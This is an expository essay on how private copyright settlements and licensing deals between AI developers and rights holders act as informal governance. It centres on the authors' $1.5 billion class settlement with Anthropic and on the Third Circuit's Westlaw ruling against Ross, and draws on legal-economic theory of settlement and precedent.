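# Private settlements and licensing deals as a form of AI governance

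## What settlements and licences are, and how they can act as rules

Authors, publishers, record labels and injured users have sued AI developers (companies that train or offer AI systems). Many of the suits concern copyrighted works that developers used as training data. Some of these disputes have ended in an agreement before any court gave a final judgment. The agreement may be a settlement, which ends a legal claim in return for money, promises about conduct, or both. It may also be a licence, which is permission from a rights holder (the person or company that owns the copyright) to use a work on stated terms. Neither is law, but some legal scholars argue that such agreements partly function as regulation, because companies that are not party to them adjust to their terms.

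Two events of 2026 show how a ruling differs from a deal. On September 29 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of court opinions that editors write for the Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. Federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow it, even in suits between other parties. Two months earlier a judge had given final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with book authors and publishers over pirated books (Euronews, *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record*, 2026). That agreement binds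 Anthropic and the people it pays, but no other developer. Still, competitors that hold pirated books, and their investors, now know that one well-advised company paid about $3,000 a work.

### What a ruling binds

Precedent is a court ruling that later courts must or may follow. In the United States, whether they must follow it depends on which court issued it. A federal trial court's ruling decides the case in front of it and binds no other court, though other judges may find it persuasive. An appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court's rulings bind them all. Saunders, a law student writing on the Anthropic case, notes that courts in other districts need not adopt the trial judge's analysis.

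A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges in the same court. Contreras (2026), of the University of Utah, compares two rulings from the federal trial court for northern California. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library of pirated books was not. In a suit by authors against Meta, another judge thought such training would usually not be fair use, and ruled for Meta only because the plaintiffs had argued their case poorly. Trial judges can also revise their own opinions. In the Ross litigation, the judge at the US District Court for the District of Delaware revised parts of his 2023 opinion before ruling against Ross in 2025.

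The Third Circuit's decision carries more weight than any of these, but the judges went out of their way to say the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, which adds that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on November 5 that US courts had still not decided whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Private deals are therefore being made while precedent is incomplete, and settling a case helps keep it incomplete. According to Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won’t Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future*, Anthropic's decision to settle deprived the public, for now, of a higher court's answer.

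The question those courts keep meeting is fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), a law firm's briefing for company boards, calls it the central issue in dozens of suits. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original into something with a different purpose;
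2. the nature of the copyrighted work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

There is no formula for combining these factors, which is one reason the outcomes are hard to predict. On the first factor, Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only to train a system and had never republished them. The Third Circuit answered that training was an intermediate step towards a rival research service. It called the use "minimally transformative at best", in a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

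A developer that loses on fair use faces statutory damages, which US copyright law allows for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 a work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to Dowers in *Illuminating the Shadows*, an interview with the copyright lawyer Vivek Jayaram.

### Three kinds of agreement

A lawsuit settlement contains a release, which specifies the claims the paying party can no longer be sued for. A narrow release leaves the payer open to other suits. The Anthropic deal, for example, did not protect the company from suits over works outside the agreement, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published while the deal was awaiting approval. Many settlements also contain conduct terms, which are promises to do or stop doing something, such as destroying a dataset or withdrawing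 a product. These terms matter at least as much for governance as the money does.

Some settlements need a judge's approval. The main example is the settlement of a class action, a suit in which a few named plaintiffs represent a large group. Group members who took no part usually lose their right to sue unless they opt out, so the judge has to ask whether the terms are fair to them. A related form is the consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce as one. Judges sometimes refuse approval. In a 2025 article on AI licensing, the law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor recall that a judge rejected the proposed class settlement over Google's scanning of books, partly because it might harm competition, and that Google later won the case on fair use. They also say that busy judges commonly approve whatever the parties propose.

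Most other settlements are private contracts. The parties sign, the plaintiff drops the suit, and the public file records that the case ended but not why. Judges usually do not review the terms.

Licences are contracts too, and a rights holder can sign one with or without a lawsuit. Amazon took a licence from The New York Times, which had not sued it. Shutterstock agreed to supply OpenAI with images, video and music for six years, according to the survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026). Other licences are part of a settlement. Copyright Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West* reports that Warner Music Group's settlement with the AI music service Udio included a licence under which Warner's artists could choose to let Udio use their work.

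| Agreement | Who must consent | Who can read it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement that a judge must approve | The parties and the judge; in a class action, absent members may opt out | Anyone, since the main terms are in the court file | The parties, through the court that approved it |
| Confidential settlement | The parties only | The parties and their lawyers | The parties, by suing for breach of contract |
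| Licence | The rights holder and the developer | The parties, plus whatever they choose to announce | The parties, by suing for breach; the rights holder may also sue for infringement if the use goes beyond the licence |

An outsider normally cannot enforce the terms of any of the three. A novelist whose books are not on the list in a class settlement has no standing to complain that the developer broke it, and a user has no claim under a licence between a developer and a newspaper. Contracts seldom give rights to people who took no part in making them, though statutes can.

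Secrecy also limits how far a term can spread, because parties cannot easily copy a clause they have never seen. Repeat players are an exception, since they expect many similar cases and bargain with future ones in mind. A record company that has signed with two AI services, and its lawyers, bring what they learned to the third negotiation. The third service may then end up with terms that came from earlier contracts it cannot read.

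### The thesis of a shadow regulatory system

*The Pay-to-Train Paradigm* by Kevin Afiesh (2026), a Note (a law journal article, usually by a student) in the *UC Law Journal*, gives the fullest statement of the idea that deals have become rules. Afiesh argues that private settlements now shape the law of generative AI and copyright more than courts or legislators do. The agreements impose licensing fees, limits on content and compliance duties, which together form "a shadow regulatory system" for access to training data. This system favours copyright holders, who dictate terms without oversight from a judge or legislature, and the dominant developers, who can afford to pay, while smaller AI companies can no longer compete. Afiesh then asks whether and how Congress should step in.

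The record does not support the claim that most of the disputes end in private settlement, on which part of this argument depends. Lemley and Noti-Victor counted more than 40 pending suits in 2025 and described developers as fighting dozens of them hard. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), ChatGPT Is Eating the World's map of the US litigation, listed 139 suits by August 31, 2026. It marks the authors' class action against Anthropic as settled and the record companies' suits against the music services Suno and Udio as partly settled, but does not mark The New York Times's suit against OpenAI or Dow Jones's against Perplexity as either. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) adds eight new suits from that month. Of the three cases in Contreras's table in which a trial court ruled on fair use for AI training, one settled, one was appealed and one was heading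 for trial on other issues.

The thesis can still hold despite this, in a weaker form. One large settlement with public terms may influence more companies than fifty quiet dismissals, so the share of cases that settle is a poor measure of settlements' influence. The claim about who benefits also has some independent support. Saunders expects that only the big technology companies and well-funded start-ups could pay sums like Anthropic's, which puts another barrier in front of newcomers. Among the parties negotiating with developers, the natural beneficiaries are incumbents, meaning established companies or institutions with enough rights, money or legal power to bargain at all. Neither argument provides a way to distinguish a deal that regulates from one that only settles a dispute.

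### When a deal counts as governance

A deal counts as governance if it changes the conduct of people who did not sign it, or binds them in practice. This definition can be tested, whereas a looser one would make the thesis true but uninteresting, because almost every contract affects somebody outside it.

On this definition, Anthropic's payment is not governance in itself, because Anthropic agreed to pay. Nor is the settlement governance because it binds thousands of authors who did not sign it. It is fairer to treat them as parties, since the named plaintiffs acted for them, they could opt out, and they share the money. A start-up that buys licences because it saw what Anthropic paid would be a clear case of governance, unless it had meant to buy them anyway.

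It is hard to show that a settlement or licence caused others to change their behaviour. Anthropic settled after Judge Alsup had ruled against its library of pirated books, so a rival that now avoids pirated books may be responding to the ruling rather than the settlement. Licensing was also under way before the settlement, since Amazon's agreement with The New York Times came months earlier. The order of events therefore proves little. Better evidence would be a contract that uses a figure from another deal, a company that cites the deal as its reason, or a judge or legislator who relies on it. A term has become a de facto rule when many parties outside the deal follow it although no law requires them to.

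The simplest way a deal can affect those who did not sign it is through the price it sets. CEPA calls the Anthropic case "both a warning and a template" and calculates that $3,000 a work is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, and fifteen times the $200 minimum for an infringer who acted innocently. Jayaram told Dowers that other defendants might "start falling like dominoes". Open Markets Institute's *Anthropic’s Deal with Book Authors Won’t Be Enough to Curb Abusive AI* suggests that developers may license in advance to avoid later legal costs. These are forecasts by commentators, and the $3,000 figure is an awkward benchmark because it settled claims over books taken from pirate sites, rather than paying for permission to train on books lawfully bought.

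Product design is a more direct route, because a developer's users are subject to terms they had no part in making. According to Copyright Alliance's summary of Warner's settlement with Suno, Suno was to phase out its existing models in favour of licensed ones, and free-tier users of the new service would be able to play and share songs but not download them. These limits bind users in practice, even if they don't know about the settlement. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* finds something similar across image generation, where many safeguards are appearing first in licensing models and platform practice, and only later, if at all, in statute. Some of these practices are ordinary business choices, though. Adobe says it trains its Firefly image models on licensed, openly licensed and public-domain content, but this would meet the test only if a deal led competitors to do the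 same.

A deal can also be used as evidence in someone else's lawsuit. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the work, and Lemley and Noti-Victor explain that courts increasingly count lost licence fees as harm to that market where a licensing market exists or is developing. A licence signed by one developer may therefore weaken the fair use defence of another that has signed none. Lemley and Noti-Victor urge judges to discount such licences, which would benefit Anthropic and Stability AI, both of which Lemley represents in some of the pending suits. Readers can accept their account of how licences affect the defence without accepting that remedy.

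Finally, legislators may model a law on a deal. Jayaram thinks that several similar settlements could encourage a mandatory licensing scheme like the ones that collect fees for songwriters. CEPA rates the chance of meaningful legislation as "dim at best" because Congress has shown little interest in the subject. Congress has written a private practice into law once in a neighbouring field, music streaming. For almost a decade, the established streaming services paid songwriters "mechanical" royalties, a fee for copying a composition, without objecting that these arguably duplicated what they already paid. Lemley and Noti-Victor write that making the payments compulsory was uncontroversial by the time Congress passed the Music Modernization Act in 2018.

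## Why the parties settle, and what the public loses when they do

Litigants seldom settle in order to make a rule for other people. They settle because both sides expect to do better than they would at trial. Economists have a simple model of when that is possible, and Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, builds it from five quantities:

- *w* is the sum the court would award if the plaintiff won;
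- *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning;
- *q* is the defendant's estimate of that same chance;
- *c* is what a trial would cost the plaintiff;
- *k* is what a trial would cost the defendant.

A trial is worth *pw* − *c* to the plaintiff, who will accept no less than that. The defendant expects a trial to cost *qw* + *k* and will pay no more. A deal is therefore possible when

*pw* − *c* ≤ *qw* + *k*, or, rearranged, (*p* − *q*)*w* ≤ *c* + *k*.

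The two sides can settle if the awards they expect differ by no more than the combined cost of a trial. Suppose the award would be $100,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on a trial will accept $50,000 or more. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50% and would spend $25,000 will pay up to $75,000, so they can settle for any sum in between. If the defendant puts the chance at 20%, it will pay at most $45,000, which is less than the plaintiff will accept, and the case goes to trial. Disagreement about the odds causes trials. A confident plaintiff can still settle, because a defendant who shares that confidence will pay more.

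### The sums in the Anthropic case

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered 482,460 works. Multiplying that number by the statutory damages available for each work shows roughly what the company could have faced without a settlement. The figures below are illustrative and leave out legal costs.

| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works | Chance of this award above which $1.5 billion is the cheaper choice |
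|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $96 million | None; a trial is always cheaper |
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million | None; a trial is always cheaper |
| $30,000 (usual maximum) | $14.5 billion | About 10% |
| $150,000 (wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion | About 2% |

The last column assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have paid nothing, which is generous to the company because Judge Alsup had already ruled against it over its library of pirated books. If avoiding a disaster would still have meant paying the usual minimum of $362 million, the thresholds fall to about 8% and 1.6%.

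The model works less well when the stakes are this large, though. Suppose a trial would have cost the two sides $50 million together. With $72.4 billion at issue, under the model they could settle only if their estimates of the chance of that award differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can forecast a verdict that precisely. The model assumes that both sides care only about average outcomes, and here neither did. A company can't treat a small chance of ruin as an ordinary expense, and the winners can't collect the full amount of a judgment that is more than the loser can pay.

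According to Lou's *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026), the authors wanted to avoid a finding of innocent infringement and the lowest rate in the table. By settling, Anthropic avoided a possible finding of wilfulness and kept its models, which the settlement did not require it to destroy.

Class certification, the order that allows a suit to proceed as a class action, made these totals possible. In a suit over ten books, Anthropic could have owed at most $1.5 million. Certification brought in many more works without requiring each author to hire a lawyer or prove a loss. The plaintiffs argued that few authors would have sued alone, since a single claim could cost more to enforce than it would bring in.

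Anthropic complained of the pressure to settle, saying the certified class, which covered millions of pirated books, could cost it as much as $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* (2025). At the maximum statutory damages per work, that total implies nearly seven million works, far more than the final settlement covered.

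US judges have worried about this kind of pressure for decades. *The Public Value of Settlement* (Issacharoff and Klonoff, 2009) cites a 1995 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner objected to forcing defendants "to stake their companies on the outcome of a single jury trial". Partly because of this concern, a federal rule has allowed appeals courts since 1998 to review a class certification order before trial.

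Other developers may face less pressure to settle. The authors suing Anthropic had a piracy claim, a favourable ruling on it, a certified class and a trial date only months away. In August 2025 the plaintiffs suing OpenAI had no certified class, and OpenAI was still trying to get their piracy claim dismissed. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara, told Bloomberg Government that Microsoft and Meta could "withstand practically anything" in damages. The same potential award will lead one company to settle and another to go to trial, depending on how much each can afford to lose.

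### Repeat players and the cases that reach judgment

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often, have little at stake in any one case and can plan for the long run.

A one-shotter wants the best result in its current case. A repeat player also cares about the precedent the case may set, and will give up money now to get a better rule for future cases. It therefore settles cases that seem likely to produce a bad rule, and litigates or appeals those that seem likely to produce a good one. As a result, precedent comes to benefit repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

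Galanter offered this as conjecture, and the evidence in the article is mixed. The US government asked the Supreme Court to review only about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. On these figures, the government's selectivity helped little, since it won about 70% of the appeals it brought and appellants in general won about two-thirds. A later commentary, *A Classic at 25*, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters to litigation.

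Anthropic only partly fits Galanter's description of a repeat player, because it could expect more lawsuits but had an enormous amount at stake in this one. Its settlement still had the effect on precedent that Galanter describes, because it kept both of Judge Alsup's rulings, the favorable one on training and the unfavorable one on the pirated library, from an appeals court. The authors could no longer challenge the ruling on training, and no higher court could turn the ruling on piracy into binding precedent. The money alone would explain the deal, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic settled to shape precedent.

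Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, instead fought Ross all the way to an appellate ruling. Ross was a direct competitor, which made it about as good an opponent as a rights holder could choose.

Repeat players also have a reason to refuse deals. If they give in too easily once, the next plaintiff will ask for more, as *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* points out. A developer facing a dozen plaintiffs has to worry about this each time one of them offers terms. In many AI copyright suits, both sides are repeat players, since record labels and news publishers expect to face developers again, so neither side has an obvious advantage in choosing which cases reach judgment. A developer's advantage should be greatest against a single author or an injured user.

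Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, but added in a footnote that this is less true when lawyers share information. Galanter had heard that settlements of car accident claims had "a kind of precedent value". Lou offers a similar hypothesis, not yet verified, that the Anthropic settlement gave authors evidence that a market for training licences exists, which could help them in later cases. If so, a party can try to shape the rules by settling as well as by litigating.

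Even without repeat players, the cases that reach judgment would be an unrepresentative sample. Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gave the classic explanation. Disputes range from blameless conduct to flagrant wrongdoing, with the legal standard somewhere between. Each side estimates, with some error, where its case falls. When a case is far from the standard, both sides still agree on who would win despite a modest error, but when it is close, the same error can lead them to expect different winners.

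*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives a numerical example. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant thinks it is one standard deviation weaker, they estimate the plaintiff's chances of winning at 50% and 16% respectively. If both views shift two standard deviations towards blameless conduct, the estimates fall to 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties still disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates now differ by about two percentage points instead of 34. Clear cases are therefore more likely to settle than close ones.

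Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, but most studies have not found this. Their more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has held up much better. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman and Lee also report an exception from their own study of New York City cases, in which settlements closely matched the expected value of trial awards, which suggests little or no selection.

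Developers that copied from pirate sites have the strongest reasons to settle, so the worst conduct may produce few rulings. Court opinions on AI copyright will overrepresent disputes in which both sides had a plausible case, and they are a poor guide to how judges would have ruled in the cases that settled.

### Precedent as a public good

An appellate ruling on AI training would help every developer, author and investor who needs to know the law. One person's use of the ruling takes nothing from anyone else, and the litigants who paid for it can't charge the others. Economists call this a public good and expect private parties to produce too little of it. William Landes and Richard Posner applied this idea to private judging in 1979, arguing that people who hire an arbitrator want their own dispute ended and have no reason to pay extra for a reasoned opinion that strangers could use for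 free.

The same logic covers ordinary lawsuits. Shavell lists precedent among the social benefits that plaintiffs tend to ignore when they decide whether to sue. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) extends the argument to the choice between settlement and trial.

Suppose, for illustration, that a clear appellate ruling would save $1 million in legal fees in each of the 139 suits on the litigation map described earlier. The ruling would be worth $139 million across all the suits, but only about $1 million to the parties in any one of them. If two parties would have to spend $20 million to get the ruling, they will settle, even though it would save far more than that across all the suits.

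A repeat player can capture more of a ruling's benefit than a one-time litigant because it will use the ruling again. But it wants a favourable rule, not necessarily a clear one, so a developer that expects to lose on appeal may prefer years of uncertainty.

With so many suits pending, some parties will still refuse to settle, as Thomson Reuters and Ross did. Settlements therefore delay precedent and affect which facts it rests on, but they are unlikely to prevent it. The delay is also harmful because developers must decide now whether to buy licences, and the contracts they sign may outlast the uncertainty that led to them.

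The public also gets something from settlement. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, shows that some victims sue only because they can settle. Suppose a victim must spend $45,000 to prepare a case and another $60,000 to try it, for an award of $100,000. After preparing the case, the victim would net $40,000 from a trial, which is less than the $45,000 already spent. If settlement were forbidden, the victim would not sue and the injurer would pay nothing. If the two can settle for $90,000, suing becomes worthwhile, and people who might cause such harm have a reason to take care.

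But where victims would have sued anyway, settlement weakens the incentive to be careful because the injurer pays less. At trial, the same injurer would have paid $165,000, including $65,000 in legal costs. In Shavell's model, either effect can be larger. The model includes only harm, precautions and legal costs, so the value of a precedent would have to be added.

### Fiss's case against settlement

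The best-known attack on settlement, Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984), is about justice more than efficiency. It responded to a movement in the American legal profession to steer lawsuits towards negotiation. *Against Settlement* argues that settlement, like plea bargaining, is sometimes necessary but does not deserve praise. The most thorough reply comes from Issacharoff and Klonoff.

Fiss began with the unequal power of the parties. A poor plaintiff may lack the information to value a claim, need the money at once, or be unable to pay for a trial. The defendant can work out what a trial would cost the plaintiff and reduce the offer accordingly. A judge can offset some of this imbalance by asking questions or calling witnesses, but has no such role in a private negotiation.

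Issacharoff and Klonoff answer that the market for lawyers has changed. Large plaintiffs' firms now pool money and expertise, and they have won settlements such as the $4.85 billion that Merck agreed to pay over the painkiller Vioxx. The Anthropic case supports them, since the pressure there fell heavily on the defendant. But their answer covers only people whom such firms choose to represent. A small developer that can't afford the market price for training data has no claim that a plaintiffs' lawyer could bring.

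Fiss next objected that consent is often fictional. The people who speak for a class appoint themselves, and most members never take part. A judge reviewing the deal has to compare it with a judgment that no court has reached, while the lawyers on both sides defend the deal they struck. Issacharoff and Klonoff point to the safeguards of notice, the right to opt out, a fairness hearing and the right to object. They concede that these often work badly, and that some deals have paid lawyers well while giving class members little more than coupons. But they argue that members have even less say in a class trial, where nobody asks them which witnesses to call and no rule requires the judge to check that the lawyers' tactics are fair to everyone.

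Notice and the right to opt out can protect class members, but people outside the class have neither, even when the deal affects prices or products. A trial would not require their consent either, but a judge has to justify a ruling under law that applies to everyone. The parties to a settlement need only satisfy each other and, in a class action, a judge whose main concern is the class.

A third complaint was that some remedies need years of supervision, and a judge who never heard the evidence has little basis for changing the terms later. Fiss's example was a 1920 consent judgment that governed the US meatpacking industry. When the companies asked for changes in 1960, the judge had to reconstruct dangers from forty years earlier that no trial had established.

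The critics have strong examples here. Coca-Cola settled a race discrimination suit in 2000 by paying $192.5 million and accepting a task force whose recommendations it had to follow unless a court excused it. Cigarette makers settled with 46 states and accepted advertising limits that Issacharoff and Klonoff doubt a trial could have produced.

Tailored remedies of this kind can help or harm people outside the settlement. Teenagers presumably benefited from seeing fewer cigarette advertisements, but Issacharoff and Klonoff themselves cite the legal scholar Richard Nagareda, who criticised the tobacco settlement for restricting competition from new entrants. The parties benefit from being free to invent terms that no court would order, but whether the public gains depends on who bears the burden of those terms.

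Fiss's deepest objection to settlement was that courts do more than resolve disputes. Judges are public officials whose job is to interpret statutes and the Constitution and give them force. When the parties settle, the court loses the chance to do this, and society bears "a price it does not know it is paying". Fiss wanted people to stop treating every settlement as a success, but he did not want to force anyone to litigate.

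Issacharoff and Klonoff reply that settlement compensates victims quickly. They argue that most mass claims apply familiar law to many similar injuries, and that the victims want money more than a declaration from a court. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a multibillion-dollar asbestos settlement because its representatives could not adequately speak for people who were not yet ill. Elizabeth Cabraser, a plaintiffs' lawyer, later wrote that thousands of claimants who would gladly have taken the money were left waiting in bankruptcy proceedings.

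These are good reasons for victims to settle, but the benefits go mainly to people with claims. An author on the Anthropic list gets a cheque without waiting for an appeal, while a start-up deciding whether to train on lawfully bought books gets no legal answer. The argument from familiar law is also weak here, because the law on AI training is unsettled. Issacharoff and Klonoff accept that in some civil rights cases nothing can replace a judgment. The training cases involve less fundamental values, but they too raise a question of law that affects many people who are not parties to them.

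The risk of a bad precedent is a better reason for outsiders to welcome a settlement. A judgment can be wrong or rest on a badly argued case, and an appellate ruling then binds people who had no chance to argue it better. The writers who sued Meta lost because they had argued their case poorly. If an appeals court had written a broad opinion on that record, it would have bound other writers too.

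Fiss granted that avoiding a decision is sometimes wise, but objected that settlement lets the litigants decide when to avoid one, and they do so for private reasons. A company may fight a badly argued case to judgment because it expects to win, and settle a well-argued one for fear of losing, so outsiders can't count on the parties to settle the cases that would make bad law.

Some of Fiss's opponents might have accepted two tracks, negotiation for routine disputes and judgment for important ones. Fiss doubted that anyone could sort cases in advance, because the need for an authoritative ruling doesn't depend on a suit's subject. The Anthropic case supports his doubt. A single agreement ended both a claim about pirated copies, for which money was a reasonable remedy, and a dispute over training that matters to the whole industry.

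## How the authors' settlement with Anthropic was made and approved

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, the suit that led to the settlement, began as a challenge to AI training in general. In August 2024, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in the federal trial court in San Francisco. They alleged that the company had downloaded millions of copyrighted books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two websites that share pirated copies, to train its Claude models. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books and bought and scanned millions more for the same purpose.

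### The split ruling and the deal

Anthropic asked Judge Alsup for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. In June 2025 he granted part of the request, ruling that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. He also held that Anthropic could lawfully scan print books it had bought, to save space and make them searchable, as he later recalled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025).

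The piracy ruling went against Anthropic, but it rested only on pretrial evidence and did not yet establish that the company owed anything. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to read every disputed fact in the authors' favour. At trial, the authors would have had to prove those facts to a jury. Anthropic could have argued that it reasonably believed its copying was lawful, and a jury that agreed could have awarded as little as $200 a work.

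In July, Alsup certified a class of people who owned rights in the pirated books, which created the enormous potential damages described earlier. A trial was due in December. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification. After both sides had finished their written arguments there, they agreed on the main terms of a settlement on August 25, 2025, and signed the full agreement on September 5.

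### What Anthropic paid for

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion plus interest into a fund for the class. It pays $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, $450 million within one year of preliminary approval, and another $450 million within two years. A large private financing or stock market listing brings the later payments forward. Anthropic gets none of the money back if few owners claim. The fund pays the same amount for each work, about $3,000 before fees and costs. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work it added to the list beyond 500,000, so a longer list would not have reduced the amount per work.

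In return, class members gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books up to August 25, 2025. The release covers downloading, scanning, storing and using the books, including to train models. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) points out that this is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial.

The release does not, however, cover any claim about the output of Anthropic's models or about the company's conduct after August 25, 2025. It protects only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff, and it is expressly not a licence to download, scan or train on anything. If Anthropic trains a new model in 2027 on a novel from the list, the novelist can sue, and the company will have to defend itself on fair use. The novelist can also sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of the novel in 2024.

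Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate sites and every copy made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. It does not have to destroy any model, although an objector asked the court to require this. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, refused the request in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She quoted Anthropic's statement that no part of either pirated dataset was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

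That representation is the company's own, and neither judge made a finding on it. Alsup had written that Anthropic made further copies of some pirated books for training. His statement and the company's can both be true only if those copies went into models that Anthropic never released commercially. The representation also does not rule out that Claude learned from the listed books, because Anthropic may have bought and scanned the same titles.

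Martínez-Olguín seems to have noticed the difference. The plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted an order for her to sign, the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which stated that Anthropic "did not use Class Members' Works to train a commercial model". She replaced this with the narrower statement about the two datasets. She also removed a clause that cited Alsup's fair use ruling as a reason for refusing remedies such as the deletion of models, so her refusal rests only on the limits of the settlement.

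### Which books made the list

The settlement covers 482,460 works, roughly one for every fifteen books that Anthropic downloaded. Publishers Weekly explains that many of the pirated files were duplicates or not books at all, and that many titles had no US copyright registration. To qualify, a book needed:

- an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, the ASIN;
- a registration with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication;
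- a registration date before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

These tests made the class action workable. Without them, a trial could have turned into hundreds of thousands of small disputes over ownership. Lawyers could use the book numbers to match a pirated file to a registration record, avoiding the errors that matching by title and author would have produced. Registration within five years of publication counts as evidence that the copyright is valid, and timely registration is generally a condition for statutory damages.

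The plaintiffs' lawyers compiled the list, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025), an article on a site that warns authors about bad deals. Alsup had first wanted the list to notify owners and to serve as evidence at trial. For the settlement, he also used it to define the class, so a book missing from the list is excluded even if it meets every other criterion. Both sides agreed not to dispute that the listed books qualified, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights.

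The many people who asked the court to add books included Italian publishers, federal employees, authors who had never registered their works, and authors who had registered several works as a group. Martínez-Olguín turned them all down because the settlement leaves claims over unlisted books untouched. But those claims vary in value. The owner of a registered book that the lawyers missed can still seek statutory damages, though without a class to share the cost. The owner of an unregistered book usually has to prove an actual loss, which may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

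### What judicial review changed

Federal judges review a class settlement in two stages. At preliminary approval, the judge considers whether the settlement is likely to be approved. If it is, class members receive notice and can file a claim, opt out or object. After a hearing, the judge decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge weighs the amount against the strength of the case and the risk and cost of a trial, and considers how well the lawyers knew the facts and how the class responded. The judge also looks for signs of collusion, such as unclaimed money returning to the defendant. Judges can refuse to approve a settlement but cannot rewrite it, though the parties will often change a term to avoid a refusal.

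The day before the first hearing, Alsup (2025) warned the lawyers that they would have to resolve critical choices before he could approve anything. On September 8, 2025, he declined to approve the deal and asked for a definitive list of works and a better plan for notice and claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*. He feared that the lawyers were making a deal behind the scenes that they would force "down the throat of authors", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reported. On September 25 he was satisfied and told the lawyers, "I do want to say this is a fair settlement," according to the Daily Journal.

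The *Memorandum Opinion* records the changes that Alsup's questions had produced. The notice to class members now contained the full release and clear instructions for opting out. Alsup made the lawyers remove promises that its readers would be paid, and wording that discouraged them from contacting the court. The notice also banned side payments to persuade owners who had opted out to rejoin. The plaintiffs' lawyers promised to collect their fees only as class members received their money. These changes helped authors in the class but left the $1.5 billion and the release as the parties had negotiated them.

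The administrator then sent notices to 594,945 possible class members and reached owners connected with 99.5% of the listed works. Owners had claimed 55% of the works by March 19, 2026, with a deadline of March 30. By mid-April the figure was 91.3%, or 440,490 works, and the Association of American Publishers later put it at 92.77%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. Much of the difference is probably explained by the size of the payment and the presence of publishers with thousands of titles each, such as Bloomsbury, which had 14,087 works on the list.

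Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, through 350 valid requests. That is about 0.4% of the list, not the .03% given in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026). Martínez-Olguín treated the high claims rate and the few opt-outs as evidence that the class approved of the deal. This is weak evidence because, once a settlement exists, filing a claim is easy, while opting out means finding a lawyer and risking the money. An author who thought $3,000 was far too little could still sensibly take it.

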